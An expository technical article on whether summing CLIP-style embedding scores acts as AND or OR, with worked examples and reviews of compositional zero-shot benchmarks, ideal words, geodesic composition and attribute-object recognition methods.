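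A further problem arises when someone multiplies label probabilities, $p(A\mid I)\,p(B\mid I)$, instead of search probabilities. Because labels are rivals for the same 100 percent, two of them can't both be highly probable, even for a picture that shows both things, and the product can't exceed 0.25. Its formula is

$$p(A\mid I)\,p(B\mid I)=\frac{\exp(\lambda(s_A+s_B))}{Z(I)^2},\qquad Z(I)=\sum_{T'}\exp(\lambda\,s(I,T'))$$

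and $Z(I)$ differs from image to image. Trager and colleagues point out that this dependence disappears from view when one looks only at the vectors. It makes no difference when labels compete for one image, because they all share the same $Z(I)$. In a search, it can reorder the results completely.

Suppose "umbrella" and "dog" are the only labels. The empty beach, which matches both equally badly, scores $0.5\times0.5=0.25$ and ranks first. The street scene scores 0.20, and the two single-object pictures score close to zero. Adding the label "a photo of a beach" would move the beach picture to the bottom if it matched that label well, and the street scene would then rank first. So with suitable additional labels, this rule can look like a good AND. But a photograph containing both objects, with scores of 0.30 for "umbrella" and 0.22 for "dog", would get only about 0.0003 because the first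 score is so much higher than the second, whereas the plain sum would rank it above all the others.

### What a well-trained score estimates

To see when the sum is right, it helps to know what contrastive training aims at. Van den Oord, Li and Vinyals (2018), in *Representation Learning with Contrastive Predictive Coding*, analysed a loss of the same form as each half of CLIP's. In image-search terms, the model sees $N$ images, one drawn from those that go with text $T$ and the rest drawn at random. By Bayes' rule, the probability that image $i$ is the matching one is

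$$\frac{p(I_i\mid T)/p(I_i)}{\sum_{j} p(I_j\mid T)/p(I_j)}$$

The softmax has the same form, so the loss is lowest when each exponentiated score is proportional to the density ratio $p(I\mid T)/p(I)$. This ratio measures how much more common an image is with this text than in general. The result does not depend on $N$.

Ryu, Yeddanapudi and colleagues (2025), in *Contrastive Predictive Coding Done Right for Mutual Information Estimation*, stress that the loss leaves a multiplier undetermined, which can differ for each item that the model conditions on. In a search with a fixed text, a multiplier that depends only on the text doesn't affect the ranking of images, but one that depends on the image would. CLIP trains in both directions, which in the ideal case prevents the multiplier from depending on the image. The text-to-image loss allows only a multiplier that depends on the text, and the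 image-to-text loss allows only one that depends on the image, so a multiplier that satisfies both must be constant. Real models fall short of this ideal. Trager and colleagues note that an embedding has far fewer dimensions than there are texts and images, so it can't represent every possible set of ratios.

Under the ideal, the summed query has an exact meaning. Write $r_A(I)=p(I\mid A)/p(I)$, which also equals $p(A\mid I)/p(A)$. The exponentiated sum is then

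$$\exp(\lambda(s_A+s_B))\;\propto\;r_A(I)\,r_B(I)=\frac{p(A\mid I)\,p(B\mid I)}{p(A)\,p(B)}$$

If two people caption the same picture without consulting each other, the summed query ranks pictures by the probability that the first writes "a photo of an umbrella" and the second writes "a photo of a dog". The sum is exactly right in this case because the two captions are independent by construction.

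Ranking pictures by the product of two caption probabilities can put a picture of only one concept above a picture of both. Suppose people caption a close-up of an umbrella "a photo of an umbrella" 60 percent of the time and, by mistake, "a photo of a dog" 0.1 percent of the time. Suppose they give each caption 2 percent of the time to a crowded street scene that contains both a dog and an umbrella, because there is much else to describe. The product is 0.0006 for the close-up and 0.0004 for the street scene, so the close-up ranks first even though it has no dog.

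Now let $A$ and $B$ stand for the two concepts appearing in a single description. The score that a search for both would need is

$$\frac{p(I\mid A,B)}{p(I)}=r_A(I)\,r_B(I)\cdot\underbrace{\frac{p(A,B\mid I)}{p(A\mid I)\,p(B\mid I)}}_{\text{dependence within the image}}\cdot\underbrace{\frac{p(A)\,p(B)}{p(A,B)}}_{\text{dependence overall}}$$

The last factor is the same for every image, so it does not affect a search. The middle factor equals 1 when the concepts are independent given the image. The sum ranks images correctly whenever the middle factor is the same for every image.

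Concepts that usually occur together can violate this condition. Suppose 30 percent of descriptions of a table setting mention both a knife and a fork, and the rest mention neither. Suppose also that half the descriptions of a blurred photograph of a single utensil mention a knife, the other half mention a fork, and none mention both. Multiplying the separate probabilities of "knife" and "fork" gives 0.09 for the table setting and 0.25 for the blurred utensil, while the true joint probabilities are 0.30 and 0. The sum therefore ranks the blurred utensil, which looks like a blend of the two concepts, above the table setting.

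The last factor also matters when comparing class labels. If two concepts are independent given the image but occur together ten times as often as chance would predict, the logit for their sum is too high by $\log 10$, or about 2.3. At a logit scale of 100, that is 0.023 in cosine similarity, enough to change which label ranks first when scores are close. Sums of concepts that often occur together therefore score too high relative to sums of unrelated concepts.

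### Rules that come closer to OR and AND

Adding exponentials instead of multiplying them gives a soft version of OR. Its logarithm, divided by the logit scale, is a score on the original scale, known as log-sum-exp:

$$s_{\text{OR}}=\frac{1}{\lambda}\log\big(\exp(\lambda s_A)+\exp(\lambda s_B)\big)$$

This combined score is never below the higher of the two scores and exceeds it by at most $(\log 2)/\lambda$. At a logit scale of 100, that is 0.007, so the combined score is practically the maximum. With a smaller $\lambda$, it behaves more like the sum. Adding raw exponentials also favours the concept with the higher top scores. In the four photographs, the umbrella close-up would get 99.7 percent of the total and the dog picture about 0.2 percent. Averaging the two normalised search probabilities instead splits the total almost evenly, as in the mixture column of the earlier table.

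For AND, each factor needs a ceiling, so that once a concept is clearly present a better match adds almost nothing. A sigmoid has one. It converts any number $x$ to a value between 0 and 1:

$$\sigma(x)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

SigLIP uses this function in training. *Sigmoid Loss for Language Image Pre-Training* (2023), which introduced the model, treats every image-text pair in a batch as its own yes-or-no question instead of making the texts compete. *BiCLIP* (2026) writes the number that goes into the sigmoid as $\lambda s+\beta$, where $\beta$ is a learned bias. With separate judgements, the soft AND and OR are

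$$\text{AND}=\sigma(\lambda s_A+\beta)\,\sigma(\lambda s_B+\beta)$$

$$\text{OR}=1-\big(1-\sigma(\lambda s_A+\beta)\big)\big(1-\sigma(\lambda s_B+\beta)\big)$$

This OR formula assumes that the two judgements are independent. With an invented logit scale of 100 and a bias of −20, a similarity score of 0.20 gives an even chance, and the photographs come out as follows:

| Photograph | Log-sum-exp | Sigmoid OR | Sigmoid AND |
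|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 0.243 | 0.999 | 0.935 |
| Umbrella only | 0.330 | 1.000 | 0.007 |
| Dog only | 0.270 | 0.999 | 0.002 |
| Neither | 0.127 | 0.001 | under 0.001 |

The umbrella close-up now gets a low AND value because it has no dog. This result depends on where the bias puts the threshold. When both scores are far below it, each sigmoid is almost an exponential, so the product of the two sigmoids ranks images as the sum does. SigLIP training starts with a scale of 10 and a bias of −10, which would put all the scores in this example far below the threshold and the umbrella close-up back in first place. The product can also give a low value to an image that contains both concepts. If the street scene's dog were harder to see and scored 0.17, the scene's AND value would fall from 0.935 to below 0.05.

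In SigLIP's training, the correct label is "yes" only for an image's own caption and "no" for every other caption, even one that describes the image accurately. SigLIP's probabilities therefore don't directly measure whether an object is present. In an ideal model, the input to the sigmoid is the logarithm of the same density ratio as before, minus $\log(N-1)$ because each image has $N-1$ wrong captions. For a batch of 32,768, this term is 10.4, close in size to SigLIP's initial bias. A sigmoid could therefore also convert CLIP scores to probabilities, after fitting a scale and a threshold on images with known contents.

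The veto requires two separate scores, one for each concept, so using SigLIP is not enough by itself. *BiCLIP* notes that people typically classify images with SigLIP by applying a softmax to the scores of all the candidate labels. The shared bias then cancels out. If someone adds two SigLIP text embeddings and applies one sigmoid to the result, the images rank the same as they would without the sigmoid, because a sigmoid never changes the order of its inputs.

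### The same rules in image generators

Energy-based models assign each image $x$ an energy $E(x)$ and a probability proportional to $\exp(-E(x))$, so low energy means high probability. *Compositional Visual Generation and Inference with Energy Based Models* (Du et al., 2020) adds the models' energies for AND and uses $-\log(e^{-E_1}+e^{-E_2})$ for OR. These are the product and mixture rules again. Summing one energy function per attribute generated faces with several attributes. Images generated with the OR rule divided equally between the alternatives.

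Adding energies relies on the same independence assumption. *Learning Energy-Based Models by Cooperative Diffusion Recovery Likelihood* (2023) derives the rule by assuming that the two concepts are conditionally independent given the image, which leads to

$$\log p(x\mid c_1,c_2)=\log p(c_1\mid x)+\log p(c_2\mid x)+\log p(x)+\text{const}$$

Adding the log probabilities of two conditional generators would count $\log p(x)$ twice and so favour images that are common in general. CLIP's ideal scores avoid this because the density ratio already divides out $p(x)$.

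*Energy Generative Modeling* (2026) tested the rules on points in a plane, using two separately trained models whose clusters had different centres. Adding their energies placed samples on a ring between the two sets of clusters, since no point was a peak of both models. Faces, by contrast, can be both young and smiling, so a generator can satisfy both models at once. In the plane, the OR rule placed samples near both sets of clusters, with more near one set because of a small mismatch in normalisation.

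## Joint prompts against summed vectors in zero-shot classification

A CLIP user can test whether an image shows a sliced banana by comparing it with the joint prompt "a photo of a sliced banana", or by encoding "sliced" and "banana" separately and adding their scores. Several test sets label each image with one attribute and one object, so researchers can count how often each method names the right pair.

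### Attribute-object pairs

Researchers call the task compositional zero-shot learning when some of the pairs in the test never appear in training. For example, a system trained on images of sliced bread and whole bananas has to recognise a sliced banana. Pairs with training images are called "seen" and the rest "unseen". CLIP with text prompts uses no training images from these datasets, so for CLIP this distinction only divides the test into two parts. It matters more for methods that compute a vector for "sliced" from labelled images.

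MIT-States combines 115 attributes with 245 objects and includes pairs such as "mossy roots" and "rusty bucket". VAW-CZSL has 440 attributes and 541 objects, and its images show more of the surrounding scene. UT-Zappos covers only shoes, with 12 types and 16 attributes, such as nubuck and patent leather. Clothing16K covers a wider range of clothes.

The difficulty depends heavily on the list of possible answers. The MIT-States dataset allows about 28,000 pairs, but the usual test involves only 1,262 seen and 400 unseen ones, according to *Open World Compositional Zero-Shot Learning*, EML Munich's summary of its own work. Earlier systems chose among those 1,662 pairs, about 6 percent of the total. The original paper, by Mancini, Naeem and colleagues (2021), introduced the open-world setting, in which every combination is a candidate, however implausible.

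Benchmarks usually report the accuracy on seen pairs $S$, the accuracy on unseen pairs $U$, and their harmonic mean:

$$\text{HM}=\frac{2\,S\,U}{S+U}$$

The harmonic mean is high only if both accuracies are high. A method that correctly classifies 40 percent of the seen pairs and 2 percent of the unseen pairs has a harmonic mean of 3.8 percent.

### Ideal words

Trager and colleagues compared joint prompts with two kinds of sum. The first adds the embeddings of separately encoded texts, such as "image of a sliced object" and "image of a banana". They call these "real words". The second uses "ideal words", which they compute by averaging joint prompts. If $u_{a,o}$ is the embedding of the joint prompt for attribute $a$ and object $o$, and there are $n_A$ attributes and $n_O$ objects, then

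$$\bar u=\frac{1}{n_A n_O}\sum_{a,o}u_{a,o},\qquad w_a=\frac{1}{n_O}\sum_{o}u_{a,o}-\bar u,\qquad w_o=\frac{1}{n_A}\sum_{a}u_{a,o}-\bar u$$

The ideal word for "sliced" is the average embedding of all joint prompts that contain "sliced", minus the average embedding of all joint prompts, $\bar u$. The sum $\bar u+w_a+w_o$, where $w_a$ and $w_o$ are the ideal words for the attribute and the object, approximates the joint prompt's embedding. No other set of sums of this form comes closer to the joint prompts in total squared distance.

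An ideal word can differ from the embedding of the word itself because it is computed from the word's combinations with other words. When Trager and colleagues gave the image generator Stable Diffusion the prompt "a photo of a green house", the word "house" affected what "green" meant in the pictures. They then computed ideal words from five colours and four objects. "Green" is just a colour with most objects, so the sum of the ideal words for "green" and "house" produced houses that were green. When they computed "green" from its combination with "house" alone and increased its weight, the pictures looked more like greenhouses. Stable Diffusion uses the text encoder's output before the final map into CLIP's shared space, so these pictures illustrate the method but do not test it for search or classification.

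The sums only approximate the joint prompts' embeddings. On MIT-States, the average squared distance from a joint prompt to its ideal-word sum was 0.23, compared with 0.43 to the average of the two real-word embeddings and 0.78 to another joint prompt. Sums approximated idioms such as "cold shoulder" and "black friday" less well than ordinary phrases.

Some of this additive structure comes from the wording of the prompts. Prompts that share the word "sliced" tend to share part of their embedding even in a text encoder with random weights. In a 2024 follow-up, Trager, Achille and colleagues found that the embeddings were roughly additive before training when the factors matched separate pieces of text. For differences of meaning that no shared piece of text expressed, the structure emerged only with training.

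For the classification test, Trager and colleagues used ViT-L/14, a large version of CLIP, and made every combination a candidate. They measured how often the pair, the attribute and the object were correct:

| Labels | MIT-States: pair | Attribute | Object | UT-Zappos: pair | Attribute | Object |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint prompts | 7.7% | 16.2% | 47.8% | 12.4% | 17.1% | 55.7% |
| Real words | 10.0% | 19.3% | 49.3% | 8.4% | 10.3% | 51.0% |
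| Ideal words | 11.5% | 21.4% | 50.8% | 10.8% | 19.2% | 55.3% |

On MIT-States, both sums beat the joint prompts while using only 360 vectors instead of 28,175. One possible reason is that, with so many joint prompts, a wrong one can easily score highest because of a quirk in how CLIP encodes that phrase. The ideal word for an attribute averages 245 prompts, so such quirks partly cancel out.

On UT-Zappos, the joint prompts most often got both the attribute and the object right on the same image, even though ideal words got the attribute right more often and the object right almost as often.

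### Picking the best pair is two separate choices

With summed scores, choosing among 28,175 pairs is the same as choosing one attribute out of 115 and one object out of 245. Let $f(a)$ be an image's score for attribute $a$ and $g(o)$ its score for object $o$. Then

$$\max_{a,o}\,\big[f(a)+g(o)\big]=\max_a f(a)+\max_o g(o)$$

The top-scoring pair combines the top-scoring attribute with the top-scoring object, so the attribute scores don't affect which object is chosen.

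Many other rules pick the same pair. Multiplying the two scores does so if the scores are positive. Taking their minimum or maximum also ranks that pair first, although other pairs may tie with it. An open-world classification test therefore cannot show whether a sum behaves like AND or like OR, since rules for both give the same answer.

Search is different. Consider two photographs with invented scores:

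| Photograph | Sliced | Whole | Banana | Bread | Sliced + banana |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A sliced banana on a plate | 0.24 | 0.21 | 0.28 | 0.20 | 0.52 |
| A close-up of a whole banana | 0.22 | 0.26 | 0.33 | 0.19 | 0.55 |

Summed scores label both photographs correctly. In the first, "sliced" scores higher than "whole" and "banana" scores higher than "bread". In the second, "whole" and "banana" score highest. Yet a search for "sliced" plus "banana" ranks the close-up of the whole banana first, because its strong banana score makes up for the wrong attribute. That score doesn't affect the choice between "sliced banana" and "whole banana" in classification, because it adds equally to both. High accuracy on MIT-States would therefore show that CLIP can identify the attribute and the object, but not that a summed query retrieves only images with both.

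Choosing the attribute and the object separately also ignores binding, meaning which attribute belongs to which object. In a photograph of sliced bread next to a whole banana, the best attribute might be "sliced" and the best object "banana", which wrongly gives "sliced banana". This error is rarely detectable in a dataset that labels each image with a single attribute and a single object.

The equivalence also requires every attribute-object pair to be a candidate. If the list contains "sliced bread" and "whole banana" but not "sliced banana", the best attribute and the best object might not be a pair on the list. Choosing a pair then means trading one score against the other, and ranking by the sum can give a different answer from ranking by the minimum.

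In *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models*, Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2026) define compositional models to require that the correct value score highest for each concept separately. They acknowledge that a list of concept values does not capture how attributes bind to objects.

Their main theorem concerns image embeddings and concepts with two possible values. Suppose the linear classifier for each concept works on all combinations of values after training on only some of them, and gives the same probabilities whichever permitted set of combinations it was trained on. Then each image embedding must be a sum of one vector per concept, and the directions that separate the values of different concepts must be perpendicular. The proof covers training sets with just over half of all combinations, and small sets made up of one combination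 plus others that each differ from it in a single concept.

Uselis and colleagues found that embeddings from CLIP, SigLIP and the image-only model DINO partly had this structure. Classifiers recognised new combinations better when the embeddings matched it more closely. In a search engine, perpendicular directions would mean that replacing a banana with bread does not change the score for "sliced", but the score for "banana" could still vary with the banana's size and visibility.

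### A search for particular garments

Trager and colleagues used the clothing photographs of DeepFashion2 for the garment search in which they subtracted the general category's average. Each query described a particular garment in a scene, such as a person wearing it while sitting on a couch, and the system was given five photographs to identify the garment. They measured the mean reciprocal rank, which is the average across queries of 1 divided by the position of the right image. As a percentage, a query scores 100 if the right image is first, 50 if it is second, and 25 if it is fourth.

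The text alone, with the garment described simply as "a shirt", scored 17.6. A baseline that averaged the text embedding and the average embedding of the garment's photographs scored 21.7. PALAVRA, a method that trains a new word for each garment, scored 28.4. The subtraction brought the score to 37.0 without any training:

$$q=t_{\text{a person wearing a shirt on a couch}}-\bar v_{\text{shirts}}+\bar v_{\text{this shirt}}$$

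Here $\bar v$ is an average image embedding. The result shows that a sum works better when the second vector adds only what the first lacks. The text already specifies a shirt, so the rest of the query has to add only how this shirt differs from shirts in general.

The score does not show that images had to match both the garment and the scene in the query. The test had 221 images of 50 garments, about four per garment. If each query had one correct image, a system that always recognised the garment but ignored the scene would score about 50.

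### Adding directions on a sphere

CLIP's normalised embeddings lie on a sphere, but the sum of two of them usually does not. In *Not Only Text*, Berasi, Farina and colleagues (2025) proposed geodesically decomposable embeddings, where the addition takes place on a flat surface that touches the sphere at one point. The researchers build the concept vectors from images instead of text.

The method starts by finding a central point $\mu$ on the sphere, the one with the smallest average squared angle to the images of a dataset. It then turns each image embedding $v$ into an arrow that starts at $\mu$ and points towards $v$:

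$$\mathrm{Log}_\mu(v)=\theta\,\frac{v-(\mu\cdot v)\,\mu}{\|v-(\mu\cdot v)\,\mu\|},\qquad\theta=\arccos(\mu\cdot v)$$

The length of the arrow is the angle between the image and the centre. Averaging the arrows of all the training images labelled "sliced" gives a direction $q_a$ for that attribute, and the images labelled "banana" give a direction $q_o$ for the object. Researchers call such single-concept vectors primitives. Images that match the text of their own label well get more weight in the average, which reduces the effect of unclear pictures. To represent a sliced banana, the method adds $q_a$ and $q_o$ and maps the result back to the sphere:

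$$\mathrm{Exp}_\mu(q)=\cos(\|q\|)\,\mu+\sin(\|q\|)\,\frac{q}{\|q\|}$$

Berasi and colleagues report that this works better for classification than a version that treats the space as flat. The comparison with joint prompts is mixed. In closed-world tests in the supplement to *Not Only Text*, the composed vectors had a harmonic mean of 29.3 on UT-Zappos, against 15.3 for joint prompts. On MIT-States, joint prompts led by 26.3 to 23.4. The composed vectors were also made using labelled training images, so their lead on UT-Zappos may owe as much to that dataset's images of materials such as nubuck as to the method of addition.

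The supplement also shows pictures that an image generator made from composed vectors. Some of the failures are blends. "Tiger" plus "horse" came out close to a zebra, and "dog" plus "forest" came out close to a bear. If the sum acted as an AND, "tiger" plus "horse" would produce a picture of two animals. These are a few selected failures, but they show that a composed vector can end up near a third concept.

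Mapping the sum back to the sphere means that the best attribute and the best object no longer necessarily win. The score of a composed vector is

$$v\cdot\mathrm{Exp}_\mu(q_a+q_o)=\cos(r)\,(v\cdot\mu)+\frac{\sin r}{r}\,(v\cdot q_a+v\cdot q_o),\qquad r=\|q_a+q_o\|$$

The length $r$ depends on the lengths of both directions and the angle between them, so it can't be split into an attribute part and an object part.

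Scaling summed text labels to length 1 can also change which label wins. Suppose an image scores 0.240 for "sliced", 0.235 for "whole" and 0.280 for "banana". With plain sums, "sliced banana" wins by 0.520 to 0.515. If the text embedding for "banana" has a cosine of 0.80 with "sliced" and 0.75 with "whole", the sums have lengths of about 1.897 and 1.871. After dividing by these lengths, "whole banana" wins by 0.2753 to 0.2741, even though the image matches "sliced" better than "whole". Trager and colleagues never normalise ideal words, so the equivalence holds exactly for their sums.

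### Five scoring rules

Vaish, Dashti and colleagues (2026), in *Compositionality with Primitives*, asked whether it is necessary to build a vector for each pair at all. They compared five rules in the open world. For CLIP, the rules are:

| Rule | Score of the pair $(a,o)$ | Source of the concept vectors |
|---|---|---|
| Joint prompt | $v\cdot t_{a,o}$ | text |
| Summed single prompts | $v\cdot t_a+v\cdot t_o$ | text |
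| Composed directions | $v\cdot\mathrm{Exp}_\mu(q_a+q_o)$ | training images |
| Separate directions | $\cos(x,q_a)+\cos(x,q_o)$, with $x=\mathrm{Log}_\mu(v)$ | training images |
| Separate averages | $v\cdot\mu_a+v\cdot\mu_o$ | training images |

In the last rule, $\mu_a$ is the central point of all training images with attribute $a$, and $\mu_o$ is the same for object $o$. The summed single prompts are the summed query, used as a class label without normalisation.

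Vaish and colleagues tested five models. Two were versions of CLIP: ViT-L/14 and a smaller one trained on a dataset called GRIT. MERU and HyCoCLIP are similar to CLIP but place their embeddings in hyperbolic space, which is curved in the opposite way to a sphere. DINOv2 learned from images alone, and an additional network linked it to CLIP's text embeddings. CLIP ViT-L/14 had these harmonic means:

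| Dataset | Joint prompt | Summed single prompts | Composed directions | Separate directions | Separate averages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIT-States | 8.03 | 10.56 | 9.37 | 10.90 | 10.40 |
| VAW-CZSL | 0.74 | 1.51 | 1.18 | 1.77 | 1.77 |
| Clothing16K | 91.67 | 85.33 | 58.81 | 92.23 | 92.11 |
| UT-Zappos | 11.76 | 9.61 | 16.41 | 8.04 | 9.33 |

The first two columns compare joint prompts with sums directly, since both use only text. On MIT-States and VAW-CZSL, summed prompts had the higher harmonic mean in all five models, though some of the differences were tiny. On MIT-States, for example, the smaller CLIP scored 4.61 with joint prompts and 4.70 with summed prompts. On Clothing16K, joint prompts were clearly better in both CLIP models and in MERU, summed prompts were better in DINOv2, and HyCoCLIP showed almost no difference. On UT-Zappos, joint prompts scored higher in four of the five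 models.

The wording of the single prompts may explain part of the loss on clothes and shoes. The attribute prompt was "A photo of an {attribute}", which did not specify that the attribute describes a garment. With the smaller CLIP on Clothing16K, replacing joint prompts with single ones reduced attribute accuracy from 93.3 to 85.6 percent but barely changed object accuracy. A joint prompt can give an attribute the meaning it has for the object named, though the same influence can mislead, as in "green house".

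On MIT-States, summing raised the accuracy of ViT-L/14 on unseen pairs from 8.04 to 13.03 percent but lowered it on seen pairs from 29.03 to 22.23 percent. The other four models also gained on unseen pairs and lost on seen ones. CLIP was not trained on MIT-States, so training on the seen pairs does not explain the difference.

The length of the candidate list may explain this. The published figures for joint prompts, 29.03 and 8.04, have a harmonic mean of 12.6, but the published harmonic mean is 8.03. A common evaluation procedure would account for the difference. Evaluators add a constant to the scores of all unseen pairs, try many values for it, and report the best result for each measure separately. The best seen accuracy then comes from a setting where only the 1,262 seen pairs can be chosen, and the best unseen accuracy from one where only the other 27,000 or so can.

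The closed-world results fit this explanation. With joint prompts, Berasi and colleagues got 30.6 percent on seen pairs, almost the same as in the open world, but 45.3 percent on unseen pairs, which had only 400 candidates. If this is how Vaish and colleagues obtained their figures, joint prompts do better than summed prompts when there are few candidates and worse when there are many. Unless the added constant is zero, the choices of attribute and object would also depend on each other.

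### Does it help to keep the concepts separate?

For image-based rules, Vaish and colleagues conclude that building pair vectors is unnecessary. Separate directions beat composed ones in every model on MIT-States, VAW-CZSL and Clothing16K. The gap was largest on Clothing16K, where ViT-L/14 scored 58.81 with composed directions and 92.23 with separate ones. Its attribute accuracy rose from 64.3 to 95.2 percent.

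The two rules differ in how they scale the concepts as well as in whether they combine them. Separate cosines scale each direction to length 1, while in the composed rule a longer direction has more influence on the sum. An average of a few images tends to be longer than an average of many, because less of the variation between images cancels out, so the composed rule may favour rare attributes. To find out which difference matters, one could also test the plain dot products $x\cdot q_a+x\cdot q_o$, which keep the original lengths but still allow two separate choices. Without that comparison, it can't be ruled out that part of the improvement comes from rescaling.

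Vaish and colleagues also measured how strongly the concept directions correlate with each other and with the vectors for pairs. For ViT-L/14 on MIT-States, the correlation was 0.45 between object and attribute, 0.83 between object and pair, and 0.53 between attribute and pair. They interpret the low correlation between object and attribute as a sign that the method separates the two. But the attribute correlates only slightly more with the pair than with the object, so a pair's vector mostly reflects its object. With summed prompts, ViT-L/14 was also better at identifying objects in MIT-States (47 percent correct) than attributes (20 percent). Some of the attribute errors may come from the labels, since the dataset accepts only one answer and a sliced banana can also be ripe.

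Another experiment tested the object vectors alone on the Waterbirds dataset, where a system has to distinguish landbirds from waterbirds, including landbirds in front of water and waterbirds on land. ViT-L/14 correctly classified 48.8 percent of the most difficult group with text prompts and 85.7 percent with separate object directions. The switch from text to labelled images may account for some of this gain, but the result supports the idea that the model can recognise an object in an unfamiliar setting.

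### The UT-Zappos exception

On UT-Zappos, composed directions beat separate ones in all five models. Vaish and colleagues point out that the dataset is narrow and that many of its attributes occur with only a few types of shoe. They argue that the embeddings of such similar pictures vary too little for the concepts to separate well, while pair vectors can exploit which attributes and shoes occur together. They measured the variation as the average squared distance from the central point:

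$$V=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}d(v_i,\mu)^2$$

In CLIP, $d$ is the angle between two embeddings. UT-Zappos had a much lower $V$ than the other three datasets. Berasi and colleagues found, for example, that images lay on average 28 degrees from the mean direction in UT-Zappos and 45 degrees in MIT-States.

To test their explanation, Vaish and colleagues whitened the UT-Zappos embeddings. Whitening stretches and shrinks the arrows along different directions until they vary equally in all of them, and removes the correlations between directions. It raised $V$ to near the level of the other datasets. The harmonic means changed as follows:

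| Model | Composed directions | Separate directions | Separate averages |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | 16.41 → 16.69 | 8.04 → 13.75 | 9.33 → 22.80 |
| DINOv2 | 12.06 → 13.64 | 3.20 → 12.40 | 2.49 → 16.17 |
| Smaller CLIP | 10.81 → 13.53 | 9.04 → 12.79 | 8.95 → 14.65 |
| MERU | 10.39 → 12.79 | 8.99 → 8.80 | 9.36 → 16.32 |
| HyCoCLIP | 8.50 → 13.01 | 5.89 → 8.14 | 5.86 → 15.11 |

Separate averages now had the highest harmonic mean in every model. Vaish and colleagues call this causal evidence that low variance contributed to the original failure.

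The experiment supports a weaker conclusion. Whitening changes the shape of the cloud of embeddings as well as its size. Doubling the length of every vector would quadruple the variance, but it wouldn't change the cosines between vectors or any prediction of the separate-directions rule. Yet whitening raised that rule's harmonic mean from 8.04 to 13.75 in ViT-L/14. Greater variance alone can't explain this improvement, but a change in the relative importance of different directions could. For instance, if the pictures differ mostly in the shape of the shoe, whitening gives more weight to subtler differences such as the material.

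For separate averages, the overall size of the cloud could matter, because mapping longer arrows back onto a curved surface changes the angles between points. The experiment does not distinguish this effect from that of the change in shape. Stretching all the UT-Zappos arrows equally would isolate the effect of size, and shrinking the MIT-States arrows would show whether low variance makes separate scoring fail there too.

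Whitening left the labels unchanged, so the success of the averages shows that separate scoring can work despite the link between materials and shoe types. But separate directions still did worse than composed ones in all five models, so whitening removed the exception for only one of the two separate rules. Vaish and colleagues did not apply whitening to the text-based rules, and the advantage of joint prompts over summed prompts on UT-Zappos remains unexplained.

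## Products and joint scores in trained attribute-object recognition

With frozen CLIP, summed prompts did better on some datasets and joint prompts on others. A model trained on labelled images of some attribute-object pairs can improve on both, but it still has to recognize pairs that were not in its training data. Some trained models predict the attribute and the object separately and multiply the two probabilities, while others score the pair as a unit. Most recent models combine the two approaches.

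### Multiplying two predictions

Misra, Gupta and Hebert used the product as a baseline in 2017, under the name "visual product". One classifier gives every attribute $a$ a probability for the image $x$, another does the same for every object $o$, and the pair's score is

$$p(a\mid x)\;p(o\mid x)$$

The attribute and object classifiers each have their own softmax, so "sliced" competes with other attributes but not with "banana". Both labels can therefore have probabilities close to 100 percent, which two labels that share one softmax cannot.

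In *KG-SP*, Karthik, Mancini and Akata (2022) returned to multiplying attribute and object scores, this time in the open-world setting. They argued that the lists of attributes and objects are short and stay the same at test time, while the list of pairs grows more than twentyfold on MIT-States. They also gave each classifier its own non-linear network, whereas the 2017 version put two linear layers on shared features. Attributes and objects need different cues. Droplets show that a car is wet, but the shape of the fur shows that an animal is wet.

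### Scoring the pair as a unit

In 2018 Nagarajan and Grauman proposed treating attributes as operators. Each object is a vector $w_o$, each attribute is a matrix $M_a$, and the pair's vector is $M_a w_o$. Adding a vector for "sliced" would move "bread" and "banana" by the same amount in the same direction, whereas the matrix moves each by $M_a w_o-w_o$, which depends on the object. But with 300-dimensional vectors, each attribute needs 90,000 numbers instead of 300, and the model has to learn them from the few objects paired with that attribute in training.

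CSP, a method by Nayak, Yu and Bach, keeps CLIP's joint prompt but replaces the words for the attribute and the object with trainable vectors, known as soft prompts. With one vector per attribute and one per object, CSP can build a prompt for every pair. The text encoder takes the two vectors in sequence and combines them, so CSP doesn't add concept embeddings.

Papers on these methods mostly compare AUC, the area under a curve. The curve plots accuracy on seen pairs against accuracy on unseen pairs as evaluators vary a constant added to the unseen pairs' scores. The area, out of 100, can't exceed the product of the two best accuracies, so 50 percent on both gives at most 25. Karthik and colleagues collected the open-world figures here before anyone used CLIP for the task. C-GQA is a dataset of everyday scenes with 278,362 possible pairs.

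| Method | Scoring | MIT-States | UT-Zappos | C-GQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attributes as operators | pair | 0.7 | 13.7 | – |
| Visual product | product | 0.7 | 19.7 | 0.33 |
| CompCos | pair | 1.6 | 21.3 | 0.39 |
| KG-SP, frozen image encoder | product | 1.0 | 22.9 | 0.44 |
| KG-SP | product | 1.3 | 26.5 | 0.78 |

The simple product tied with the operators on MIT-States and clearly beat them on shoes. CompCos, the pair-based method that Mancini, Naeem and colleagues introduced along with the open-world test, did best on MIT-States. Much of KG-SP's lead elsewhere came from fine-tuning the image encoder, as the bottom two rows show.

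### When the attribute depends on the object

Suppose a photograph shows a pale, round piece of food. It could be a slice of banana, a peeled banana seen from the end, or a bread roll. It isn't sliced bread, which looks quite different. With invented probabilities, the product gives the wrong answer:

| Pair | Correct probability | Product of separate probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Sliced banana | 40% | 26% |
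| Whole banana | 25% | 39% |
| Whole bread | 35% | 21% |
| Sliced bread | 0% | 14% |

Each classifier is right about its own label. The object is a banana with a probability of 65 percent, and the food is whole with a probability of 60 percent. But more than half of the probability for "whole" comes from the possibility that the object is a bread roll. If the object is a banana, it is more likely sliced (62 percent).

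The remedy is to make the attribute's probability depend on the object:

$$p(a,o\mid x)=p(o\mid x)\;p(a\mid o,x)$$

This formula holds whether or not the attribute and object are independent. For the sliced banana, it gives 0.65 × 0.62, or about 40 percent. *Learning Conditional Attributes for Compositional Zero-Shot Learning* (2023) used it to recognise the object first and then the attribute. *A Conditional Probability Framework for Compositional Zero-shot Learning* (Wu, Lai and colleagues, 2025) also built on it. *Hierarchical Visual Primitive Experts for Compositional Zero-Shot Learning* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of "old", which means something different for a car and for a cat.

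Choosing the object first can still miss the most probable pair. If bread has a probability of 55 percent, spread evenly over five attributes, and banana has 45 percent, all of it for "sliced", then bread is the most probable object but "sliced banana" is the most probable pair.

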